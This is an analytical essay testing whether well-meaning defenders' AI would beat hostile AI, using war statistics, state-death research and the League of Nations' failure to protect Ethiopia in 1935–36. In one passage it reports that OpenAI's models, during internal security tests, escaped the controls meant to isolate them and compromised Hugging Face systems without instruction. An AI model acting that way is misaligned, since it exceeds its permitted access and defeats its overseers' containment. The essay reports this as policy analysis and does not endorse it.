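# Do well-meaning defenders reliably win arms races? Cases where they lost, and what these imply for defensive AI

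## The claim that good actors' AI will stop bad actors' AI

Artificial intelligence can help people do harm. It can find software flaws that a thief can use, and many researchers worry that later systems will help with weapons. An AI system may also do damage that nobody asked it to do. A common answer is that other AI will protect people from these harms. According to this argument, well-meaning people, companies and governments outnumber criminals and aggressive states, own more and better computers, and will run defensive AI, meaning AI that detects, prevents or stops harm by people or other AI systems.

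If good actors' AI will stop bad actors' AI, a company can give a powerful model to everyone without much worry, because the good uses will contain the bad ones. Otherwise, somebody has to control who gets such systems or slow their development. The claim describes a contest between a well-equipped, well-meaning majority and a hostile minority. Very little about that contest is specific to computers, and military and technological history has many examples of it.

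### The claim in its advocates' words

The best-known early statement of this claim dates from December 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what they shared. Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively restrain the bad ones, and he expected the same of AIs: "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared the alternative of a single AI far stronger than everything else, with nothing to counteract it if it failed or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) reproduces much of the exchange.

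Musk's part of the interview explains why the two men thought the comparison with people would carry over to AI. He wanted AI to be an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are. Elektor Magazine concluded that AI that develops as a part of people will be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other. The optimism about AI therefore depends on optimism about people and how well they already restrain one another.

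Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a shorter version of the claim in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Meta was releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and the interviewer asked what would happen if attacking proved easier than defending. LeCun said the choice was between keeping the technology secret and opening it as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred opening it. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said. He gave the same answer when asked about a person who builds an AI to dominate others, comparing the good AIs to police and armies.

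OpenAI now makes a more limited claim. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its October 2026 set of policy proposals, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which rapid progress gives the people who protect computer systems a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI says the window closes when advanced means of attack become widely available. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had used the phrase in August in *The Defender's Window*, which says only that AI may shift the economics "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders".

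In 2015, Altman expected the good AIs to prevail as the normal state of affairs, and he promised that everyone would have whatever OpenAI developed. The 2026 claim covers only computer security, applies only for a limited time, and depends on companies and governments acting in time. Brockman also reports that OpenAI now gives its cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts. The newer claim is much easier to defend, but it is a poor reason for leaving dangerous AI alone, because the defenders' advantage may soon run out and they would need to act quickly.

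The broad version of this claim still has advocates. Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

### Five premises

Neither Altman nor LeCun set the argument out step by step. Getting from "most people are good" to "good AI will stop bad AI" takes at least five premises, and history can test each of them:

1. Well-meaning actors are the majority, and they will act together.
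2. They have better means: more money, more people, better equipment.
3. Their restraint, such as keeping rules and testing for safety, does not handicap them.
4. They stay ahead of the aggressor as the technology changes.
5. Being ahead gives them protection.

When Altman refers to humanity's "collective force," he conflates being the majority with acting together. OpenAI's recent documents treat joint action as something people still have to arrange. Its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, proposes principles for a collective response, and Brockman asks AI laboratories, security firms and software maintainers to share what they find, because no company can manage alone.

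Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the clearest case that good actors will have better means. In a public letter of July 2024, reported by TIME, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, answered that not all large actors are benevolent, and that countries with young institutions and few resources face much more danger from AI-powered attacks. His second point is harder to answer, because well-meaning actors may be enormously rich in total while the hospital under attack has one overworked technician. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes defenders as often outnumbered and short of resources. This is hard to reconcile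 with the first two premises unless one distinguishes defenders' total numbers and resources worldwide from those available at the point of attack.

The earliest objection that restraint puts good actors at a disadvantage came soon after the claim itself, from Alexander on Slate Star Codex. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI until confident in it, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and provide a lead. Publishing everything removes that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing it.

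Alexander's argument assumes that AI might jump from feeble to superhuman within weeks or months, and that such an AI would be hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Part of his argument holds even without the jump, because taking care still puts careful parties at a disadvantage to careless ones. Whether that disadvantage decides a contest is an empirical question.

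Advocates disagree about how the good side would stay ahead. LeCun wanted wide release so that the good side would progress faster, but an open release reaches the bad side on the same day. Any lead must then come from elsewhere, perhaps from having more people working on defence or from adopting new tools faster. Zuckerberg accepted this and based his case on computing power. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg had conceded that hostile states can steal advanced AI and was proposing to give it to them for free. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, which came before the October proposals, would instead equip trusted defenders "faster than adversaries can adapt". It is uncertain how long a lead this would give them. Brockman estimated that open-weight models with cyber capabilities were only a few months behind the best models.

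Whether a lead protects anyone depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to stop the attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more loosely as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The spending definition, which comes from military studies, is more useful for history because spending can sometimes be measured. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in computer security, cites Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) for an early formal treatment and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) for applying it to cybersecurity and examining what happens as both sides invest more. The paper also notes that such results assume defenders do invest, and that an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

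A little arithmetic shows how this bears on the other premises. Suppose the well-meaning side has $r$ times the attacker's resources and commits a share $s$ of them to the defence. Suppose also that it must spend $k$ for every 1 that the attacker spends, and that the attacker puts everything into the attack. Then the defence holds only if

$$s \cdot r \ge k.$$

A coalition with ten times the attacker's resources ($r = 10$) that commits a fifth of them ($s = 0.2$) has an effective advantage of 2. It loses if stopping an attack takes three times the resources needed to launch one. Greater resources ($r$) are not enough if the members commit too little ($s$) or if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending ($k$). The formula is crude because it assumes that the resources needed for defense grow in proportion to those used in the attack, and it leaves out surprise and time.

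Time may be the worst omission. In Miotti's example, a virus spreads and kills in days while a treatment takes years to reach people, so even a richer defender can be too late. The value of $k$ is also not fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools that find flaws in software can also help people who want to exploit them, so work on defence may shift the balance towards offence. The report also cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity.

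### Arms races, aggressors and good faith

In an arms race, rivals keep improving weapons or tools in response to each other, but governments have been wrong about whether a rival was really competing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two cases. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one, but Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers told him it would take three to four years.

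The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a build-up that fits a state's security environment badly "suboptimal arming". The atomic scientists had little intelligence about Germany, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges that they were right to press ahead in 1942. But the bomb still shouldn't count as a race that the well-meaning side won against a determined rival, because Germany had largely dropped out.

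A good-faith actor seeks to protect rather than seize, and keeps its agreements. An aggressor starts the attack or breaks the rules for gain. Both terms refer to conduct in a particular contest, because who crossed the border first or broke the treaty does not depend on who won. Histories are a less reliable guide to which side was good, since victors write most of them and rarely cast themselves as villains. A reader who relied on them would find that the good side nearly always won.

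Most real parties are a mix of aggressor and defender. The Soviet Union was an aggressor in September 1939, when it joined Germany in carving up Poland, and a defender from June 1941, when Germany attacked it. A defender may also run a brutal empire elsewhere. Good intentions don't settle whether an AI company's models will act as defenders or aggressors either. In its October proposals, OpenAI acknowledged that during internal security tests its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

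### What counts as losing

Losing a battle, losing a war and ceasing to exist are very different outcomes. The United States lost badly at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 but won the war. Finland lost the Winter War against the Soviet Union in March 1940 and gave up territory, but remained an independent state. Rome destroyed the Carthaginian state in 146 BC, so it had no chance to learn from its defeat.

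Altman's view that society can contain "occasional bad actors" allows for some defensive failures. Police fail to prevent crimes every day, and society survives. Miotti replies that attackers need luck once and defenders need it every time, but this is true only where a single successful attack does irreversible damage. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the losses AI could cause would be recoverable, and history has far more examples of recoverable losses than irreversible ones.

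### What a list of failures can prove

The claim may also mean that well-meaning defenders always win, that they win reliably, or only that they usually win. Its advocates do not always distinguish between these versions.

A single counterexample would refute LeCun's claim as worded, because he said "always", but he was speaking in conversation and it would be uncharitable to hold him to that word. Altman made a different kind of claim, comparing many AIs with one dominant AI. Cases where defenders lost, however many, would not refute that comparison without evidence of how people fare under a single unchecked power.

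"Reliably" is the version that matters most for policy, and its meaning depends on the stakes. Imagine a defender who wins 95 per cent of contests, each independent of the others. The chance of winning twenty in a row is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. For a shop worried about theft, 95 per cent is excellent. For anything where one loss is final, it is alarming. (Real contests are not independent. Defenders learn from one attack to the next, and so do attackers.)

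Estimating how often defenders win requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome across all comparable cases, not only the memorable ones. A list of twenty defeats could come from twenty-five cases or two thousand. Selection effects also distort the record, because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or chosen. Aggressors tend to attack when they expect to win, and attacks that a strong defence deterred never became wars, so looking only at wars makes defenders seem to lose more often than they do. Missing records can have the opposite effect, since peoples whom a conqueror wiped out early may have left no evidence of their defeat.

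Cases where defenders lost are better evidence about the claim's premises than about how often defenders lose. When a large coalition loses because its members did not join the fight, the case counts against the assumption that the majority will act together, but it leaves open whether a united majority would have won. The cases that most damage the claim are those in which the defender had the numbers, the weapons or the lead and still lost. Estimating how common such defeats are requires starting from a list of wars compiled without regard to who won.

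## How often the defending side has won wars

The Correlates of War dataset, compiled by the political scientists J. David Singer and Melvin Small, covers wars since 1816. It records who took part, who started each war, who won and how strong each state was, using measures such as soldiers and steel production. No dataset records which side acted in good faith, because coders would never agree about motives.

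Researchers who want to estimate how often the well-meaning side wins have to use a proxy that somebody has recorded. Four are available: how democratic a state was, whether it started the war, whether it was the stronger side, and whether it survived. None of them measures good faith well, and the results differ a lot depending on which one a researcher picks.

### Democracies

Democracies are probably the closest match to what people mean by the good side. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies have won more than three quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815. One reason they give is that a leader who loses a war is likely to lose the next election, so elected leaders tend to start only the wars they expect to win. Another is that free societies produce soldiers who show more initiative. Reiter and Stam reject two explanations that would have better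 supported optimism about AI, that democracies are richer and that they come to one another's aid.

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counted the wars again under two definitions. The first, which he took from the political scientist David Lake, treats a state as democratic if it scores at least 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. By this rule, democracies fought in 31 wars, winning 23, losing 5 and drawing 3. They won 82 per cent of the wars excluding draws, and 74 per cent including them. The second definition, Reiter and Stam's own, takes whichever side was more democratic, even if neither was a democracy. That side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71 per cent.

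Desch then excluded wars that he thought could not test whether democracy affected the result. These were wars in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on at least two of three measures (iron and steel output, soldiers and population), wars in which an undemocratic ally did most of the fighting, and wars in which one side had far more at stake. For example, Lake's method treats the Second World War as a single democratic victory, which hides the fall of France in 1940 and the Soviet Union's part in beating Germany. About 85 per cent of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the war.

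Only 21 of the 75 wars on Desch's longer list pass this filter, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. Tossing a fair coin 21 times gives at least 12 heads about a third of the time. Under the stricter definition of democracy, nine wars remain and the democracies won six.

Desch's filter leaves so few wars that they could hardly reveal a modest advantage. It also excludes wars that are relevant here. Desch does not credit the Allies' victory in the Pacific to democracy, because they had 13 times Japan's iron and steel output and 10 times its population. But Altman and Zuckerberg expect good actors to have superior resources, so a war that democracies won by being much stronger supports their view. Desch's result counts only against the hope that good actors would still have an edge over equally strong opponents.

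Britain, Israel and the United States also account for about 56 per cent of the cases among the most democratic states and 75 per cent of those states' victories. Desch suspects that wealth and a safe location helped some countries both to become democratic and to win. Britain has won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648, and it was not a democracy for much of that time. France, with land borders and powerful neighbours, won 18 of 31.

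The larger problem is that democracies have often been the aggressors. Their 23 victories include the Mexican–American War, which gave the United States a large part of Mexico. Judged by conduct, Mexico was the defender, so the war should count as a loss for the good side rather than a win. Nobody has checked how many of the other victories should also be reclassified.

### The side that starts the war

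The coding of who started each war is the closest thing to a record of aggression. Reiter and Stam used it in a statistical model of 197 cases, each one state in one war, that also accounts for each side's strength, allies, terrain and strategy. In their estimates, which Desch reprints, starting the war makes a large difference to whether a state wins.

The model is a probit, which adds up the influences on a state into a score and turns the score into a probability using the cumulative normal curve, $\Phi$. For a state in the middle of the democracy scale, starting the war adds 0.91 to the score. Suppose two such states go to war and are alike in everything else that the model measures. Their chances of winning must add up to one, so the attacker's chance is roughly

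$$\Phi(0.91/2) \approx 0.68,$$

and the defender's is about 0.32. On this rough reading, a defender who is evenly matched on paper loses two times out of three.

In the same model, being democratic helps defenders too. Each point on the democracy scale adds 0.064 to the score of a state under attack, almost as much as the 0.068 it adds for an attacker. Desch objects that democracy has one of the smallest effects of any variable in the model, but he measures that effect per point on a 21-point scale. A ten-point difference would raise a defender's chance of winning from 50 to about 74 per cent. The similar figures for attackers and defenders also give little support to the idea that democracies win by choosing their wars carefully, since that should help only the side that chooses. Desch found no sign of such careful choice when he ran the model on his fair fights alone.

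Part of the attacker's advantage may come from surprise and choosing the time and place. Much of it is probably a selection effect, because states of every kind attack when they expect to win. Suppose 100 states each have a hostile neighbour. Eighty have good defences, and an attack on any of them would succeed one time in ten. The other twenty have poor defences, and an attack would succeed four times in five. The neighbours know this, so only the neighbours of the weak twenty attack, and sixteen of those twenty states fall.

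A historian with a complete list of these wars finds that defenders won 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. If the neighbours had attacked all 100 states, the defenders would have won 76 per cent of the wars. Strong defences deterred most of the neighbours, so 84 per cent of the states survived intact. These percentages all describe the same defenders. People living in these states would care most about the 84 per cent, which nobody can work out from a list of wars.

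Real aggressors often misjudge their chances, so the distortion is smaller than in the example. The record can also make defenders look more successful than they were, because some give in without fighting. Austria did not fight when Germany annexed it in March 1938, so it lost its independence without losing a war. The side that starts a war is also not always the aggressor. Israel struck first in June 1967 with Egyptian troops massed near its border, and historians still argue about whether it was defending itself.

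### Stronger and weaker sides

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the ratio after this adjustment was at least five to one. Because the measure is a product, the gap is smaller than it sounds, and a country with just over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent qualifies ($3.2 \times 3.2 / 2 \approx 5$).

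The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so "won" includes cases in which the weaker side merely held on. Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars*, which followed the article, extends the count to 200 conflicts and divides nearly all of them by period:

| Period | Conflicts | Stronger side won |
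|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

By the late twentieth century, a large advantage in people and soldiers no longer gave even odds of a clear victory.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the match between the two sides' strategies matters more than their strength. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while one using an indirect strategy tries to wear down the enemy's will to continue, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and make an occupation expensive. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, nearly five years on average compared with under three. He thinks delay hurts the stronger side because its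 public and leaders expected a quick victory.

This explains some of the defeats, but not most of the trend. Wars with differing approaches rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. If the win rate for each kind of war had stayed constant, that shift would have lowered the stronger side's overall win rate from about 74 to about 67 per cent. It actually fell from 88 to 49 per cent, so something else must also have changed. The book discusses several possible causes, including the spread of modern weapons and the rise of nationalism.

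These figures are evidence against the claim that good actors will win just because they have more people and equipment. But Arreguín-Toft's scheme treats the stronger side as the attacker, which was true in most of the wars, so in many of the upsets a weak defender held out against a strong attacker. In Vietnam, the United States was ahead by about 50 to 1 on his measure and left in 1973 with its own territory untouched. A strong defender can't withdraw like this and has much more reason to keep fighting, so its chances are probably better than the last row of the table suggests.

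### States that disappeared

A defender may care more about surviving a war than winning it. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, calls the worst outcome "state death", which happens when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

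One death every three years sounds rare, but the world had only about a third as many states as it has now, or roughly 65. That makes the risk for a typical state about 1 in 195 each year. Over the 129 years to 1945, the chance of surviving was therefore about

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{195}\right)^{129} \approx 0.52.$$

This crude estimate fits the historical record quite well. Fazal points out in *State Death* that nearly half the states that existed in 1816 are gone. Some, such as the smaller German and Italian states, became parts of a larger nation, and not all of their people regretted it. Still, a danger that a government could reasonably have ignored in any given year removed about half the world's states within a few generations.

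About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of a return. Poland disappeared in 1795, after Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided it among themselves, and reappeared more than a century later. If a quarter of states died violently and half of those returned, then roughly one state in eight died violently and never returned, which is a high rate for an irreversible outcome.

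Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. States lying between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Such a state could be peaceful, well run and reasonably well armed, and still disappear because of a quarrel between its neighbours.

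After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam did take over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove Iraq out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although they moved no borders. She attributes the change mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then had the power to enforce. Fear of nuclear war also helped, and so did trade, which let countries get resources without seizing them.

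This is the best evidence so far that a majority can restrain aggressors. Most governments had agreed on a rule, and a very powerful one was often willing to back it. The states that benefited had not become better at defending themselves. Altman and LeCun hoped that spreading power widely would keep people safe, but Fazal gives much of the credit to a single dominant state. She also doubts that the rule will last without enforcement. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was its most serious test since the Second World War.

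Statistics on state death depend on who counted as a state. Britain signed treaties with Indian rulers in Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which many Indian leaders took as recognition, but it never opened diplomatic missions there and later conquered them. For the nineteenth century, a count limited to recognised states leaves out many of the peoples whom empires absorbed, most of whom were defenders who lost. Douglas Lemke's book *How States Die* adds territorial contenders, groups that held land without outside recognition, in new data going back to 1810. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Lemke finds that the rule protecting sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered the death rate of these contenders even more than that of recognised states.

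### Six centuries of war deaths

An average over two centuries could hide a slow drift in favour of attackers. One argument against such a drift is based on the estimated share of humanity killed in war each year, which fluctuated enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought on horseback, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. No invention between those dates pushed the rate far outside its range in the first 250 years.

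Computer security seems to fit the same pattern. Computing has become ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so petty criminals now carry more powerful computers than governments once had. Cyberattacks still happen, but they have not come to dominate the economy. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1980 and 2020, only somewhat faster than the economy. Reading a human genome has also become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased.

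This stability may be because attackers also have to defend. An army has to hold the land it takes, and a gang of hackers has to keep rivals and police out of its own computers. A tool that makes attacking easier therefore makes the attackers more vulnerable too. If so, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs to explain why it would when gunpowder, aircraft and the internet did not.

This argument is weakest in using the worldwide death rate to measure the offence-defence balance. The balance concerns a particular attacker, a particular defender and whatever they are fighting over, so it can move a long way while the worldwide death rate stays level. In the First World War, defence was very strong, and the long stalemate killed millions. The number of deaths in a war may depend mostly on how many a government will accept before it gives up.

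Damage from cyberattacks is a similarly flawed measure of which side is winning. People put their money and businesses online only to the extent that they can protect them, so losses can remain a steady share of the online economy whichever side is gaining. For example, better encryption has been a huge gain for defenders, but it is hard to see in the damage figures. In the Second World War, teams of experts broke the German Enigma cipher after years of work. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly.

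Control of territory might be a better guide to who has been winning than war deaths per head, which don't show whether one group has absorbed another. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago must have held far less than 1 per cent. So over the very long run, powerful groups have absorbed weaker ones on a vast scale.

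Even if the average balance between attack and defence never changed, an attacker could still conquer a society during a temporary advantage. The advantage only has to last as long as the conquest takes. If defences catch up twenty years later, the conquered society is still gone. Knowing that the advantage will not last may even encourage an aggressor to use it quickly. Such conquests seem to be the most damaging objection to the argument from stability, and the states that Fazal counted as dead include many that lost in this way.

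Another objection, that the worst wars have become deadlier, has not held up well under criticism. In these estimates, which begin only in 1400, the yearly death rate never passed 100 per 100,000 people before 1600 but has several times since. However, war deaths are heavy-tailed (a few enormous wars account for most of the total), and a few extreme events cannot establish a trend. For the same reason, the absence of a world war since 1945 does not show that the danger has passed.

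### Defeats that leave no witnesses

Historians learn about defeats from people who survived them or watched them happen. Imagine 1,000 islands with no contact between them. Raiders attack each island once a century, and one attack in ten kills everybody and burns the records. After ten centuries, the number of islands with anyone still alive is about

$$1000 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 349.$$

Each surviving island has a chronicle that describes ten attacks and ten successful defences. A scholar who collected all 349 chronicles would count 3,490 successful defences and no defeats, although raiders had destroyed nearly two thirds of the islands. Collecting more chronicles wouldn't correct the figure, because the destroyed islands have none.

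It is tempting to conclude that the survivors have learned nothing about the risk, since only survivors can look at a record and the record of a survivor always looks good. That goes too far, or at least many people who think about probability would say so. Suppose an islander considers two possibilities equally likely at the outset: that an attack destroys an island 10 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent of the time. An island gets through ten attacks with a probability of 0.35 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. If the islander may treat survival as evidence like any other, the chance that the risk is the lower one rises from 50 per cent to

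$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.35} \approx 0.72.$$

The other view is that the figure should stay at 50 per cent, because if the island had not survived, there would have been no islander to find that out. The two views differ on whether one's own existence can count as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. Both sides can agree that the chronicles do not justify the naive conclusion that the defence never fails.

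Ordinary military history has this problem much less than the islands do, because someone usually survives to record what happened. Roman writers described the end of Carthage, and records of Poland's partition survive in several countries. Among past wars, the problem is most severe for small societies without writing whose conquerors had no interest in them. Only a disaster that killed everyone would be certain to be missing from history, however likely it had been.

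## When a well-meaning majority failed to act together

In October 1935, about fifty governments agreed that Italy had attacked Ethiopia in violation of its treaties and promised to help. Seven months later, Italy had conquered the country. This case directly tests the premise that a well-meaning majority will contain an aggressor, because the governments agreed on who the aggressor was and were together far stronger than Italy.

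### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Ethiopia and Italy both belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up in 1920 to keep the peace. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, its founding treaty, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant counted as having committed an act of war against all the others. In December 1934, Ethiopian and Italian troops fought at Wal-Wal, an oasis inside Ethiopia where Italy had built a fort, and Ethiopia appealed to the League on 14 December. Italy insisted on separate arbitration under a 1928 treaty of friendship. The arbitrators, two of whom were Italian officials, took until September 1935 to find Ethiopia blameless, and Italy used those months to ship an army to East Africa. Haile Selassie, the Ethiopian emperor, described the delay in his *Appeal to the League of Nations* (1936), a speech he gave after his defeat.

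Ethiopia's emperor had tried to buy weapons in the first half of 1935, but many governments declared an arms embargo on both Ethiopia and Italy. Swissinfo points out that Ethiopia, unlike Italy, had no arms industry. The embargo therefore hurt Ethiopia, the weaker side, much more. When Italy invaded on 3 October, it had nearly 600 aircraft, at least as many tanks and about 2,000 guns, while Ethiopia had 13 aircraft, four tanks and about 200 guns.

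The League's economic sanctions began on 18 November. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* reports that nearly all members complied. They stopped selling Italy weapons, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned the export of some raw materials. The ban left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel but covered aluminium, which Winston Churchill later called almost the only metal that Italy produced beyond its own needs (reprinted in TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*).

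These sanctions might have defeated a slower aggressor. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to use up Italy's foreign currency, but the war lasted seven months.

On 2 November, League members discussed adding oil to the sanctions on Italy but put off the decision. The Spectator (1935) reported that the Soviet Union and Romania had formally offered to stop exporting oil to Italy if the other producers did the same. The League dropped the proposal in January 1936. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, revived it in March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it.

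Eden had replaced Samuel Hoare, who had tried to end the war by giving Italy much of what it wanted. In December 1935, Hoare and the French premier, Pierre Laval, drew up a plan under which Ethiopia would cede most of the land Italy had occupied and receive a corridor to the sea. Italy would also get economic rights over most of southern Ethiopia. French newspapers published the plan, and the outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. According to TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*, the public largely forgot about oil in the excitement.

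Italy's troops and supplies meanwhile went through the Suez Canal, where Britain had the forces to stop them. A British minister estimated that Italian ships paid £700,000 in canal dues in 1934 and £2,000,000 in 1935, according to Hansard (1936), the record of parliamentary debates. A canal company official said that an 1888 convention forbade closing the canal to Italian ships, according to the Evening Post's *Closing of Suez* (1935). But fear of war probably mattered more than the law. When one member of Parliament called for closing the canal in May 1936, another asked whether this would lead to a European war. Hansard also records the opposite worry, that Italy's success would encourage any future aggressor.

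Ethiopian armies counter-attacked in December 1935 and in places reached the border of Eritrea, an Italian colony. Italy responded with mustard gas. It had signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical weapons in war and had been in force since February 1928, according to SIPRI's *Italo Ethiopian war*. Italian aircraft dropped about 330 tons of the gas in four months. Haile Selassie told the League that barrels of gas had done little harm at first, because soldiers could see them and keep away. From late January 1936, groups of up to eighteen aircraft sprayed it as a fine rain over soldiers, villages, pastures and rivers. Ras Emru, one of Haile Selassie's commanders, recalled that his men could disable tanks with their bare hands but could do nothing about the gas. The League's members imposed no further sanctions in response.

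Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May, and Mussolini announced the annexation four days later. The League decided to end the sanctions on 4 July, a few days after the emperor's speech. Britain recognised the annexation in 1938.

### Whether the League could have stopped Italy

The League's failure to stop Italy is weak evidence about majorities if its members could not have stopped Italy anyway. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that sanctions on minerals would have forced him to retreat within a week. This was surely an exaggeration. A League committee of experts found in February 1936 that even a universal oil embargo would need about three months or more to take full effect. An embargo by League members alone would only have made oil more expensive for Italy, unless the United States, which was not a member, limited its exports to their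 usual pre-1935 level.

Ristuccia concluded in his working paper that an embargo on crude oil by the League alone would have failed. In the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), he also included fuel oil and the residues that Italian refineries used, and concluded that an embargo on all of these could have worked with only limited American help. Strang is more pessimistic about getting that help. The United States produced two thirds of the world's oil, its neutrality law gave President Roosevelt no power to impose an embargo, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

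Closing the canal was a better option because it did not depend on American companies. Roosevelt thought it would have stopped Italy. But it might have started a war in the Mediterranean, and it might not have worked, since Italy already had a large army and stocks of supplies in East Africa. Helping Ethiopia arm itself would have required the least from other countries. Haile Selassie said he had never expected them to shed their soldiers' blood, but had asked many times for money to buy weapons and been refused. A loan in early 1935 seems unlikely to have provoked a European war.

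Britain and France had reasons for doing so little. Strang finds that British voters strongly supported the League and that the government feared a crushing election defeat if it did not impose sanctions, while senior ministers and officials wanted above all to avoid fighting Italy. France wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany. Ristuccia argues that the two governments tried to save both the League and their friendship with Italy, and lost both.

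These governments may not have been well-meaning. France hardly acted in good faith when it privately gave Italy a free hand in Ethiopia in January 1935. But excluding such governments weakens the premise of a well-meaning majority, because those willing to make sacrifices to defend Ethiopia were not the majority.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Governments can fail in this way even when each of them would gain by acting. The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows how. Each of $n$ parties decides whether to stop an aggressor, and any party that acts loses $c$. If at least one acts, every party gains $b$, which is larger than $c$; otherwise nobody gains anything. Each party would rather act than let the aggressor win, but would most like somebody else to do it.

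Suppose that the parties are identical and choose at the same time without talking to one another. Let $q$ be the chance that any one of them does nothing. A party that acts gets $b - c$ for certain. A party that does nothing gets $b$ unless all the others do nothing too, which is worth $b(1 - q^{n-1})$ on average. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where everyone leaves the choice to chance with the same odds and nobody can gain by changing those odds, the two options must be worth the same. This gives $q^{n-1} = c/b$, so the chance that nobody acts is

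$$q^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a party that acts loses half as much as each party gains from the action, so that $c/b = 0.5$. The chance that the aggressor goes unopposed then rises with the number of parties, from 25 per cent with two to about 46 per cent with ten and 49 per cent with 52, the number of nations that Haile Selassie said had promised him help. Each party also acts less often as the number grows, from half the time with two parties to only about 7 per cent of the time with ten.

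What a party loses by acting has a much larger effect than the number of parties. If an aggressor's threats raise $c/b$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance that none of ten parties acts rises from 46 to 78 per cent. Mussolini made such a threat when he let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. If a party loses very little by acting, so that $c/b$ is 0.01, the chance that none acts is only 0.6 per cent. This case is the most favourable reading of Altman's hope that many AIs will stop the occasional bad actor. The hope is sound if whoever stops one loses little by doing so, but having many AIs does not make that loss small.

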